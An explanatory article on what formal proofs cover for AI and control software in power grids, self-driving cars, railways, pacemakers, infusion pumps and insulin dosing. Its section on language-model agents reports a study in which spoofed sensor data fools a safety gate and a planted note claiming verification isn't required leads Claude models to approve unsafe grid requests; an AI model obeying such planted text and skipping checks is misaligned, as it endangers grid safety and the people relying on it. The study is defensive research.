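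A plan can also come with a certificate that limits how much more it costs than the cheapest one. In the same example, suppose the first generator costs £20 per megawatt-hour and the second £50. Any plan then costs £5,000 an hour minus £30 for each megawatt from the first generator. That generator can supply at most 60 megawatts, so no plan costs less than £3,200 an hour. The repaired plan costs about £3,400, so it is provably within £200 an hour of the cheapest. *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch* (2025) describes networks that supply this general kind of certificate. For steady-state planning, repairing and checking individual answers looks more practical than proving a large network safe for every demand, because an operator can send any answer that fails to a conventional solver.

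### What the proofs about dynamics cover

The optimal power flow results above all concern steady states. They don't cover the seconds after a generator fails, or even whether generators can move from one setting to the next in time, which Giraud and colleagues leave for future work.

The proofs about dynamics involve much smaller models. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) uses two machines, with

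δ′ = ω, ω′ = −ω/2 − (sin(δ + π/3) − sin(π/3))

where δ is how far the angle between the machines has moved from its normal 60 degrees, and ω is how fast it is changing. If the angle grows, more power flows between the machines and pulls them back together. Past 120 degrees, the pull is too weak to hold them, and they can fall out of step. The paper trains networks to find a *contraction metric*, a measure of distance under which neighbouring trajectories converge, and checks each candidate with interval arithmetic. A successful certificate proves that the machines settle back to normal from any starting state in a region defined by the system's energy. The widest tests covered angles up to 43 degrees either side of normal, but the guarantee doesn't extend to every combination of angle and speed in that range. The neural network here helps to find the proof and doesn't control anything.

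*A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) formally verifies learned stability functions for small grids but only tests them on medium-sized ones, because formal checks become too slow. It argues that success on enough small grids means validity on medium ones "can be almost assured". This may be a reasonable prediction, but the functions remain unproved for medium-sized grids.

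Other work trains the controller too. *Power System CBFs* (2026) describes a learned controller whose commands pass through a neural barrier certificate, and a second whose control rule is learned together with a Lyapunov function. The second controller uses a simplified model that eliminates the power-flow equations at buses without generators. Reachability tools can keep those equations for grids of moderate size. CORA, for example, has proved that a 14-bus network recovers from a fault, but no AI was involved.

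### Language-model agents and the evidence they share

Language-model agents for grids mostly call conventional software and interpret the results. The US government's Argonne National Laboratory has built one such system, GridMind. Its agents schedule generation and simulate hurricane damage, and the laboratory says all of GridMind's numbers come from trusted tools. This prevents the language model from inventing the power flow on a line, but the result can still be wrong if the tool's inputs are wrong.

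*Agreement Is Not Assurance* (Xia, 2026) uses a simulated local grid with 123 buses and 26 solar installations to test what happens when an AI agent and the guard that checks its requests rely on the same false data. The agent asks to let some of the solar installations export more power, which raises the voltage. An ordinary guard estimates the current voltages, simulates the request and approves it if no voltage exceeds 105 per cent of normal. But an attacker who controls the installations' reported data can make the estimated voltages look safe.

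Xia's gate adds two checks. The first takes voltage readings from up to four customers' electricity meters, which the attacker doesn't control, and adds the predicted rise to each. The gate chooses the meters where the request should raise voltage most, because an attacker could manipulate a choice based on estimated voltages. The second check then makes a quarter or half of the requested change and compares the measured rise with the predicted one.

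Across 1,654 requests, all deliberately close to the limit, the two gates performed as follows:

| | Ordinary gate with bad-data tests | Xia's gate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests approved under attack | 95% | 3.1% |
| Unsafe requests approved when records list a solar unit on the wrong phase | 42% | 12% |
| Safe requests rejected, with correct data | 3% | 22% |

These figures come from simulation. Xia also proves a bound that applies only at points with a meter reading. If a meter reads up to 0.3 percentage points too low and the prediction underestimates the rise by up to 0.1 points, the voltage there can exceed the limit by at most 0.4 points. The proof doesn't establish how large those errors will be in service.

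Attacks designed for the new gate succeeded more often. One made solar units report that they were already near full output, so the simulation predicted almost no further rise, and the gate approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests. Calculating the rise from the operator's commands instead of the reported output fixed that flaw. Attacks adapted to the corrected gate still got 20 per cent of unsafe requests through.

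Xia then put three Claude models in the agent's place. Without a gate, they usually checked the meters unprompted, and none of their decisions caused a violation in 174 unsafe cases with false data. When they were given a planted note saying that verification wasn't required, two of the models approved three unsafe requests between them. In another test, two models could call the gate as a tool, and they did so in 93 to 100 per cent of episodes. Making the gate compulsory didn't reduce violations, because almost all the violations came from requests that the gate had approved. So at least for these models, the quality of the check mattered more than whether the agent had to use it.

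Measurements that share a route have also caused trouble without an attacker or a language model. *Towards Safety and Security Testing of Cyberphysical Power Systems by Shape Validation* (Geiger, Hacker and colleagues, 2025) describes a European frequency controller that received three supposedly independent measurements in January 2019, two of which passed through the same substation. When a telecommunication line failed, the measurements appeared frozen, and the resulting frequency deviation led the French operator to disconnect about 1.7 GW of industrial demand. The paper shows how software could find the shared route by applying logical rules to a description of the network, as long as someone keeps that description accurate.

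### When many operators use AI

A proof about one controller may also fail to cover what happens when many companies install similar ones. *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game* (Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues, 2025), from the US research organisation RAND, simulates generating companies and suppliers taking turns to choose how much power to produce or use. Companies without AI consider only options close to their current one, while those with AI consider every option. Total welfare rose steadily when few companies used AI, but when many did, more runs fell into a much worse state and rarely recovered.

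Every company sometimes makes a bad choice at random. An AI user's bad choice can be very large, and the next company may be unable to compensate for it. When Tapia and colleagues restricted AI users to nearby options too, the system became stable again. The three other advantages they tested, including faster decisions and better choices, did no comparable harm.

The model is an economic game with no frequency or voltage, so RAND gave general readers the wrong impression when it said the team had run "thousands of simulations of a working power grid". The working paper hadn't been peer reviewed, and the team couldn't fully reproduce the earlier model it built on. The study is best read as an argument for limiting how far any one controller can move the grid at once, a limit engineers can enforce with a simple guard.

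### The Iberian blackout

The blackout that cut power almost completely in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 is a good test of what a proof on the usual models would have covered, though nobody has attributed it to AI. The official investigation, by an expert panel set up by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, found a cascade of excessive voltage. It was the first known blackout of this kind in Europe. As voltage rose, protection systems disconnected generators, and losing plants that had been absorbing reactive power pushed the voltage higher still. Many renewable plants ran in a mode that didn't adjust their reactive power to the voltage. Spain lost more than 2 GW of generation within about 20 seconds, and automatically disconnecting customers failed to stop the collapse.

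A proof based on the DC approximation would not have covered the overvoltage, because that model holds every voltage constant. A proof based on the swing equation for the whole grid would not have covered it either, because that equation contains no voltages. A controller proved to keep frequency within a limit could even make an overvoltage worse. Disconnecting customers helps when frequency is falling, but it also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

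The AC equations include voltage, but a steady-state proof usually assumes that every plant stays connected. Suppose three plants each lower the voltage by 2 per cent of normal, and the specification allows up to 111 per cent. A disturbance raises the voltage to 110.5 per cent, so the grid counts as safe in the steady-state model. But if one plant is set to disconnect at 110 per cent, the voltage rises to 112.5. If the second is set to disconnect at 112, the voltage reaches 114.5, and the third may disconnect too.

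A hybrid automaton can represent this, with connected and disconnected modes for each plant and the plant's protection settings as the guards. A proof on that model could show whether the cascade is possible. The modellers would have to think to include voltage protection, and they would need the real settings and delays of a very large number of plants, including small solar installations that the grid operator can't observe directly.

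### What operators and regulators ask for

The US electricity industry is developing a method for assessing AI. EPRI (2026), a non-profit research organisation that works with utilities, announced the SAFERai.power initiative in August. The initiative will produce an open-source assessment tool, templates for evidence from suppliers and users, and a framework that covers failure modes, levels of autonomy and guardrails. EPRI doesn't call for mathematical proofs in the announcement, but the templates would be a natural place to record a proof and its assumptions.

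NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, is among the more than 25 founding members. Its chief executive, Jim Robb, said the work would lay the foundation for understanding AI's benefits and reducing its risks. His statement supports assessing AI but doesn't set any requirement. RAND goes further and recommends that regulators require power companies to report any use of AI in the electricity system, and that regulators let the companies test it in controlled trials first.

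Saman Zonouz, who helped plan an October 2026 National Academies workshop on AI in the grid, wants a grid that keeps operating safely even when an AI system fails or an attacker compromises it (Georgia Tech, *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI*, 2026).

The European Union's binding AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is intended as a safety component in supplying electricity, gas, heating or water. Developers of such systems must manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight and achieve suitable accuracy and robustness. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

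The Act doesn't require a formal proof, and its definition of a safety component is hard to apply to grid software. The recitals describe a component that protects infrastructure but isn't necessary for it to function. A learned monitor that prevents overloads would probably count. A neural network that only calculates the cheapest generator settings might not, even though its mistakes could cause an overload.

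## What has been proved about AI in vehicles?

Simple equations predict a braking car's position well for a few seconds. Traffic is harder to model because other drivers choose what to do. If the car ahead can brake or accelerate at up to 5 metres per second squared, then after one second it could be anywhere along a 5-metre stretch of road, and after four seconds anywhere along 80 metres. A car could not drive at all if it had to be safe whatever anyone else did, so researchers assume limits on what other road users will do. Most also assume that the car detects those road users correctly.

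### A following distance with a proof behind it

The best-known model of this kind is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance company, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They concede that no car can rule out every accident, since a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't escape if one of them swerves into it. RSS instead aims for a car that never causes an accident. It interprets the legal duty of care through five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is limited, and avoid any accident you can without causing another.

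The first rule becomes a formula. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates for its whole response time ρ and only then brakes. The smallest safe distance is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if that is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, a is the rear car's greatest acceleration, b is the braking it can guarantee, and B is the hardest braking expected of the front car.

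Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it brakes and 55.1 metres while braking from 21 m/s. The front car stops in 25 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 40.4 metres, or two seconds at 20 m/s.

If a wet road cuts the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the required distance rises to about 58.8 metres. A car that still kept 40.4 metres would hit the stationary car in front at 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. The guarantee therefore depends on accurate measurements of the tyres, brakes and road.

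Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these numbers because safer values make the cars less useful. Without a limit on B, the rear car would have to treat every car in front as stationary, and the distance in the dry example would be 65.4 metres.

When the distance becomes unsafe, the rear car has ρ seconds to respond and must then brake at b or more until the distance is safe again. This is the *proper response* in RSS. The proof is an induction over successive dangerous moments, much like the proof for a car approaching a wall. A car can also deal with each neighbour separately and obey the strictest of the resulting limits. This works because RSS never requires a car to speed up for another approaching from behind, which could conflict with the need to brake for a car in front.

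### What the proofs cover

Mobileye's original RSS proofs were done by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, found inconsistencies when they wrote out the definitions rigorously. They also listed nine verification tools that could not express the properties RSS needs.

In the 2023 paper *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove that the distances set by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) prevent collisions between two cars in one lane, whether they drive in the same direction or towards each other. They also proved that any shorter distance allows a collision in the worst case. They left sideways movement for later work. The single-lane argument doesn't carry over to it directly, because a car can start drifting the other way without stopping first. Their model also omits tyre friction.

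Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, had earlier found collisions that the formula misses. It compares only where the two vehicles stop, but they can collide before then. Suppose the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front vehicle, a heavy lorry, at only 4. At 20 m/s, with the other numbers unchanged, the formula gives a safe distance of zero, but the rear car closes in by almost 1.9 metres before it has slowed to the lorry's speed. This doesn't contradict the computer-checked proof, which assumes that the front vehicle can brake harder than the rear car's guaranteed minimum. The problem arises if an engineer adjusts B to suit the vehicle in front and forgets that assumption.

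Koopman and colleagues (one of whom worked at Intel) list many reasons why the guaranteed braking may be lower than expected. Brakes overheat, get wet and wear out. A downhill slope reduces braking, and in a tight bend the tyres need some of their grip for turning. Using a single worst-case value everywhere would be safe but impractical. If the car always had to assume it could brake at only 1 m/s², as on ice, it would need 206 metres to stop from 20 m/s, even on a dry road.

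One proposal is to divide the operating envelope into many smaller ones, each with its own limits and proof. A dry, flat motorway might be one and an icy hill another. The proof within each can be absolute, as long as the car has correctly identified which envelope it is in. That assumption is easier to test than one covering all conditions, but a patch of black ice could still put the car in a different envelope before anything detects the change.

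None of these proofs concerns the AI that drives. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) connects them to AI through the Simplex architecture, in which an unverified planner drives while the RSS condition holds and the proper response takes over when the condition fails.

### Can a rule assign blame?

RSS is also claimed to ensure that a car following its rules will never be to blame for an accident. Hasuo (2022) explains in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that the absence of collisions is a theorem, while the claim about blame is an informal argument from principles that nobody has formally defined. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a particular society accepts.

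RSS assigns blame based on when a situation became dangerous and who then failed to respond. Roohi and colleagues show that if sensor data is delayed, two cars can calculate different safe distances for the same moment, and therefore different times for when the danger began.

Acceptable driving also depends on context. *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts* (2021) gives the example of a blocked road, where a driver may reasonably enter the oncoming lane for a moment. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses real driving data to learn how much each party does to avoid a collision in a given scene. The learned allocations permit less timid driving than worst-case assumptions do, but they describe how people share the effort, which may differ from how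 they ought to share it.

People who weren't on the road can also be to blame for a crash. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. *What's my role?* (2024) traces responsibility to the company's weak safety culture and risk analysis, and to its failure to check that the safety driver was paying attention. Rules about distances between road users don't cover these failures. RSS is therefore more convincing as a specification for safe driving than as a way to decide who is at fault.

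### Verifying every plan before the car follows it

RSS fixes a response in advance for each type of situation. In online verification, the car instead checks its own plan for the exact situation it is in, several times a second. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, describe the procedure:

1. Any planner, including a learned one, proposes a trajectory.
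2. The verifier calculates every place that each other road user could lawfully reach over the next few seconds.
3. It finds the last point on the proposed trajectory from which the car can still escape all of those places.
4. From that point it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre, which must end in a state where the car can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a permitted place.

The car may follow the proposal only if all this succeeds. Otherwise it continues with the last plan that passed, including its fail-safe ending. Since the car starts at a standstill, it always has a verified plan to follow.

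The escape manoeuvre can be a stop or a swerve. With Pek and Althoff's settings, a car travelling at 12.5 m/s needs about 23 metres to stop behind a stationary vehicle but only 15 metres to change lanes, so the verifier can intervene later if the next lane is free.

They ran 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7 Series and report that the car stayed safe in all of them. They describe three in detail:

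| Situation | Fail-safe manoeuvre | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|
| A planner picks random speeds and weaves about, with a foam car in the lane | Brakes to a halt | 13 ms |
| A simulated car cuts in and brakes hard | Swerves onto the shoulder | 26 ms |
| A foam pedestrian, with simulated movement, enters the lane | Swerves into the next lane, then stops | 23 ms |

Pek and Althoff recorded human drivers on a 17-kilometre route into Munich and ran the verifier's checks on the recordings to see how often it would interfere in real traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64 per cent) failed. Pek and Althoff judged 47 of these failures justified, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 of them because the model didn't include right-of-way rules. The longest false alarm would have lasted 1.75 seconds and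 slowed the car by 30 per cent. That seems tolerable for a research system, though passengers would want fewer false alarms.

Pek, Manzinger and colleagues tested online verification on critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic (*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, 2020). The car executed only safe trajectories, even when its planner did not account for other traffic. Tech Briefs describes the test environment as a simulation built from drives through Munich. Recorded road users can't react to the simulated car, so such tests provide little evidence of whether its manoeuvres would confuse people. Scimex's *Self-driving cars drive more safely with new algorithm* lists BMW among the funders.

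The computing time needed for verification depends on how busy the road is. In *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gruber and Althoff start with a crude, cautious model and refine it for as long as time allows, so that a result is always available. In *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2024), each component that proposes a behaviour must supply its own fail-safe trajectory, which a verifier checks against worst-case predictions. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) presents a supervisor for an autonomous race car as a way of approving AI-based planners, but the supervisor's first version had difficulty with moving obstacles.

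Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their own guarantee depends on others obeying traffic law, with some allowance for individual violations. In the BMW experiments, the model also assumed that pedestrians move at no more than 2 metres a second, and a running child is faster than that. Engineers can raise the limit, but the car will then have to slow down near every pavement.

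### No formula for a pedestrian

Pek and Althoff also make the much stronger assumption that the car detects each obstacle as soon as it comes into view. In the Uber crash, US investigators found that the sensors had picked up the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and kept changing its prediction of where she was going. A proof about braking distances doesn't help if the software fails to recognise that the car needs to brake.

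The survey *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) points out that formal verification depends on a precise specification. An inequality is enough for braking, but a specification for vision would have to say which arrangements of millions of pixels show a pedestrian, including one behind a pushchair in the rain, and nobody knows how to write that. Proving that a photograph's label is stable doesn't show that the label is right. Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative" and would surround AI with simpler guards.

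The most studied attempt to include a camera in the proof is TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system. A neural network uses images from a camera on the aircraft to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and that line. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

Researchers have used two methods to replace the camera with something easier to analyse. In 2023, Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced it with a table of error probabilities. To build the table, they ran the network on a representative set of images and counted how often it gave each answer for each true position. This turned the closed loop into a small probabilistic model, from which a program could calculate the chance of the aircraft leaving the taxiway or turning too far.

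Such a probability depends on the images and on whether one error makes the next more likely. Suppose the network gives a wrong reading in 2 per cent of frames, and three wrong readings in a row take the aircraft off the taxiway. If errors are independent, the chance for any three frames is 0.02³, or 8 in a million. But if the cause is a shadow along the taxiway, the first error makes the next two almost certain, and the chance is close to 2 per cent. The same table of errors gives probabilities that differ by a factor of 2,500. This concern is realistic, because Daniel Fremont and colleagues had already found conditions in a flight simulator that sent the aircraft off the runway entirely.

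Sydney Katz and colleagues at Stanford instead trained a second network to generate plausible runway images from the aircraft's position. They joined it to the steering network, so that the combined network had only a few inputs, and proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. The guarantee is absolute rather than probabilistic, but it covers only images that the generator can produce, which excludes snow if the generator never learned to draw it.

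### Perception contracts

A *perception contract* states how wrong the perception system may be in each situation. Engineers prove that the closed loop is safe if the contract holds. They can't prove that the contract holds, so they test how often it does.

A contract for the following distance might require that the car never overestimate the gap by more than 2 metres or the front car's speed by more than 1 m/s. If the car measures 20 m/s, the front car may be doing only 19, and would then stop in 2.4 metres less. Adding both margins raises the required distance from 40.4 to 44.8 metres. Sayan Mitra's group at the University of Illinois also works in the other direction. They start from the safety proof, calculate how much error it allows, and check how often a real vision system, such as one for lane keeping, stays within that limit.

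Contracts improve on a general claim that the vision system is accurate, because they identify which errors matter. For instance, overestimating the gap is dangerous, while underestimating it only annoys the passengers. But the test results apply only to conditions like those tested. Al-Refai and colleagues list the lack of safety guarantees under changed conditions as a shortcoming of AI agents for vehicles, power systems and other fields.

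The amount of testing required is also a problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want fewer than one death in a billion hours, yet say that around 100,000 hours of recorded driving could validate the sensing. They propose using independent sensor systems. If two systems independently fail in one hour in 32,000, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, showing that one system fails no more often than that individual rate takes about 95,000 hours without a failure. But fog or glare can affect both systems, and 100,000 hours of data can't show that such shared failures are rare enough.

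### What railways proved first

Railways have the longest record of proved control software, partly because they largely avoid the perception problem. Tracks determine where a train can go, and the operator controls all the other trains. Paris began using formally verified software for train protection on the RER A line in 1989.

The best-known case is Métro line 14, which opened in 1998 without drivers. Its engineers wrote the safety-critical software in the B method, which starts from a mathematical specification and refines it step by step into code, with a proof at each step. Jean-Raymond Abrial, who invented the method, reported in 2006 that the software had about 86,000 lines of code and required 27,800 proofs. A computer completed all but 8 per cent of them, and people spent about seven months of work on the rest. The proofs took far less work per line than those for the seL4 operating-system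 core, though B restricts programmers to a simpler style of code.

Paris Métro Line 14 shows that proof can work in a commercial project and in a system that carries the public every day. The proof established that the code matches its specification, but safety also depended on correct braking figures and track data. The software doesn't have to recognise a person on the rails because doors along the platform edge keep passengers off the track. None of the proved software was AI, and few cities could install similar barriers along their roads.

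### What the rules ask for

Present rules for automated driving mostly ask for tests, documents and audits. UN Regulation 157, which covers cars that keep their lane on motorways without the driver's attention, does contain a physical condition much like those in RSS. When another vehicle cuts in, the car must avoid a collision if the time left before impact exceeds

v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second. At 10 m/s, this is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of 11.8 metres. A manufacturer could try to prove that its planner meets this condition. The approval process, however, relies on an audit of the safety case together with tests on tracks and public roads.

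The European Union's rules for fully automated vehicles, Regulation 2022/1426, combine an assessment of the manufacturer's safety analysis with tests. They suggest a target of one death in ten million hours of operation. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the federal government requires them to report certain crashes.

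None of these rules requires a formal proof or treats one as sufficient evidence. A manufacturer may include a proof in its safety case, and an assessor then decides how much weight to give it. Industry standards give formal methods slightly more support. IEEE 2846, which grew partly out of RSS, lists the assumptions about other road users that a safety model should state, but does not set their values. ISO 26262, the main standard for electronic faults in cars, recommends formal verification of software for the more dangerous functions. The European railway standard EN 50128 "highly recommended" formal methods for its two most critical levels.

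## What has been proved about AI in medical devices?

Patients vary far more than manufactured parts such as car brakes. A unit of insulin can lower blood glucose twice as much in one person as in another, and its effect on the same person changes during the day. A proof about a medical device therefore has to hold for a range of bodies, or for one body that has been measured. The oldest proofs in this field involve no AI and largely avoid this problem, because they concern timing and buttons more than physiology.

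### A pacemaker and a heart that may do anything

In *Modeling and Verification of a Dual Chamber Implantable Pacemaker*, Jiang, Pajic and colleagues modelled a pacemaker that senses natural beats and supplies missing ones in both an upper heart chamber (an atrium) and a lower one (a ventricle). They worked from descriptions by the manufacturer, Boston Scientific, and wrote the pacemaker's five timers as timed automata.

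Their heart model is deliberately crude. Each chamber may beat at any moment within a chosen interval after its last beat. If that interval runs from zero to infinity, the model covers every sequence of signals that the pacemaker could receive, so nobody needs to know anything about the patient. Jiang and colleagues used the program UPPAAL to prove two limits:

- Ventricular beats are never more than 1,000 milliseconds apart, which is 60 beats a minute.
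- The pacemaker never paces the ventricle less than 400 milliseconds after its last beat, which is 150 beats a minute.

These proofs cover one set of timer settings, while doctors can choose many others.

The team then added a mode-switch algorithm, a feature of real pacemakers. When the atria beat abnormally fast, a dual-chamber pacemaker can pass the fast rhythm on to the ventricles. The algorithm is supposed to detect this and stop the pacemaker from following the atria. With it added, the first limit no longer held. When the pacemaker switched back to normal, a different timer took over, and the next pulse could come 150 milliseconds late, equivalent to a rate of about 52 beats a minute.

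The switch could also never happen. The pacemaker ignores atrial signals for 50 milliseconds after each ventricular beat. If signals arrive every 180 milliseconds and it misses one, it measures a gap of 360 milliseconds, and only gaps under 350 milliseconds count as fast. If this happens often enough, the algorithm never detects the fast atrial rate.

The crude heart model also has limits. When restricted to healthy heart rates, it couldn't reproduce a known fault in which a pacemaker's pulse travels backwards from the ventricle to the atrium and triggers another pulse from the pacemaker, in an endless loop. Jiang and colleagues reproduced the fault by adding conduction between the chambers, then proved that a simplified version of the manufacturer's correction ends the loop.

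### The infusion pump and its buttons

From 2005 to 2009, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps (Lee, 2011, *Toward the model-based development of a GPCA reference implementation*). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. FDA researchers responded with a project to publish generic pump models and safety requirements that any manufacturer could use.

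Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011), in *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, took the generic model of a pump for pain relief, which lets patients press a button for extra doses. Three of the team worked at the FDA. They translated the model by hand into timed automata with more than 50 states, and sorted the 97 safety requirements as follows:

| Requirements | Number | Example |
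|---|---|---|
| Proved on the model | 20 | No extra dose during the start-up test |
| Too detailed for the model | 23 | The pump recalculates the remaining drug before each extra dose |
| Could only be checked on the finished pump | 31 | Every log entry has a date and time |
| Too vague, or about the pump's surroundings | 23 | Interruptions at low flow "should be minimal" |

All 20 held, but only after Kim and colleagues added time limits that the FDA's model lacked. For example, the original let the pump wait indefinitely for a nurse to finish entering a dose. The team then generated code automatically from the verified model and ran it on a real pump. They hand-wrote the code that connects it to the hardware, and tested that code instead of proving it correct.

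The model doesn't include a patient. If a nurse enters the wrong dose and it is within the pump's limits, verified software will deliver it faithfully. Data entry therefore matters, and Masci, Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Formal Verification of Medical Device User Interfaces Using PVS*, analysed it in the source code of a real pump. They found four errors:

| Keys pressed | What the pump did |
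|---|---|
| 100.1 | Registered 1001 without a warning |
| 200.1 | Rejected it as too high, although the limit was 1,200 |
| 9.9.1 | Registered 9.91 |
| 10.09 | Registered 10 |

The pump didn't allow decimals from 100 upwards, so it ignored the decimal point in 100.1 and registered 1001, which could cause a tenfold overdose. The same key sequences caused similar problems on another manufacturer's pump.

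Masci, Oladimeji and colleagues, in *Using PVSio-web to demonstrate software issues in medical user interfaces*, found 30 design problems in nine commercial devices from six manufacturers. On some devices, pressing a key once too often made the value jump from the minimum to the maximum or back. According to a manufacturer's safety notice, users had accidentally set an insulin pump to its largest dose in this way, and one developed severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood glucose). Formal methods were useful here because they found faults in devices that hospitals were using and did not need a model of the body.

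### The Bergman model of glucose and insulin

The safety of an insulin controller depends on the patient's physiology. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose and an algorithm sets how much insulin the pump delivers. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Levels below 70 are the more urgent danger because they can lead to coma.

The Bergman minimal model describes the patient with three equations:

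G′ = −S_G G − X(G + G_b) + D

X′ = −P₂X + P₃I

I′ = −n(I + I_b) + u/V

G is the difference between the patient's glucose and its usual level G_b, and I is the same difference for insulin in the blood, whose usual level is I_b. X is insulin's delayed effect on glucose, D is glucose arriving from food, and u is the pump's rate. S_G, P₂, P₃, n and V are constants that differ between patients. With average values, insulin in the blood halves about every 7.5 minutes, but its effect takes about 28 minutes to halve even once the extra insulin has gone. The pump can't remove insulin, so after an overdose it can only stop delivering more.

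The model doesn't include digestion, so someone has to supply D as an input. It also leaves out exercise, which can make insulin work more strongly for hours, and the sensor, whose readings lag behind blood glucose by several minutes. In the equations, insulin enters the blood immediately, but real pumps deliver it under the skin, where it takes time to absorb.

Larger models include more of this but are harder to prove things about. *In-Silico Functional Verification of Artificial Pancreas Control Algorithms*, by Sankaranarayanan, Bortz and colleagues, instead proposes searching for failures by simulating millions of meal and dose patterns on a more detailed model. There are infinitely many possible patterns, so this is still testing, although they call it exhaustive.

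### What it costs to cover every patient

The following example illustrates the arithmetic and is not dosing advice. A patient's glucose is 200 mg/dL and the target is 120. If each unit of insulin lowers glucose by 40, the patient needs (200 − 120)/40 = 2 units. But if each unit actually lowers it by 75, those 2 units lower glucose to 50, which is dangerously low.

To guarantee that glucose stays at 70 or above for every sensitivity from 40 to 75, a controller starting at 200 can give at most (200 − 70)/75, or about 1.73 units of insulin. A patient whose sensitivity is 40 then ends at 131 instead of the target of 120. The gap grows with the starting level. From 300, the same patient needs 4.5 units but can have only 3.07, and ends at 177. If doctors can measure sensitivity well enough to narrow the range to between 40 and 60, the limit at 200 rises to 2.17 units, and the patient can have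 the full 2 units needed to reach 120.

The calculation also has to include insulin that is still working, to avoid the danger doctors call insulin stacking. Suppose a patient with a sensitivity of 75 takes 1.73 units, and half of it has acted by the time glucose reaches 135. A rule based only on that reading would permit another 0.87 units, and together the doses would take glucose to 5. A rule that also counted the insulin still to act would permit none.

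*Glycemic Safety Tube* (Singh, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses the Bergman equations to prove a guarantee for a range of patients. Each constant in the equations may lie anywhere in a known range, and meals may arrive unannounced at any rate up to a limit. The controller is a fixed formula rather than a neural network.

Part of the proof resembles the thermostat's check at the two edges. At the upper limit, insulin must lower glucose faster than the largest permitted meal raises it. At the lower limit, the body must raise glucose faster than the insulin still acting lowers it. For an average patient whose usual level is 120 mg/dL, glucose at 70 recovers at 0.028 × 50 = 1.4 mg/dL a minute, so the remaining insulin must lower it more slowly than that. The proof also requires a strong enough pump and fast enough clearance of insulin.

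Singh and colleagues call the controller model-free because engineers don't have to fit it to each patient, but the guarantee still depends on the equations, the ranges, the limit on meals, and estimates of insulin levels that the sensor can't measure. The proof assumes that the estimation error never exceeds three standard deviations. If the errors were independent and followed a bell curve, they would exceed that limit about 0.8 times a day with a reading every five minutes. The team also ran the controller on a simulator with 13 state variables, but the theorem doesn't cover that simulator.

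### When a network predicts glucose

Many learned controllers choose a dose by predicting its effect. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton checked whether such predictors obey the basic rule that more insulin should lower the predicted glucose. They trained several networks on real patients' data and bounded the outputs using range propagation. Networks trained in the standard way broke the rule even though their predictions were accurate.

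One likely reason is that people take insulin when they eat, so the data often show glucose rising after a dose. A network can learn from this that insulin raises glucose, and a controller that relies on the network might then give more insulin to a patient whose glucose is already low. *A Physiologically-Constrained Neural Network Digital Twin Framework for Replicating Glucose Dynamics* (2025) also warns that data-driven models may treat correlations as causes. Kushner and colleagues trained networks that obeyed the rule with little loss of accuracy.

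The rule constrains only the direction of the effect. A network that predicts a fall of 40 per unit satisfies it even if the true fall is 75, so the overdose in the example could still happen. *Guaranteed Conformance of Neurosymbolic Models to Natural Constraints* describes a stronger approach that bounds how far a network's predictions can stray from a trusted model. The predictions are then about as reliable for a particular patient as the trusted model is.

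### Guards for learned dosing

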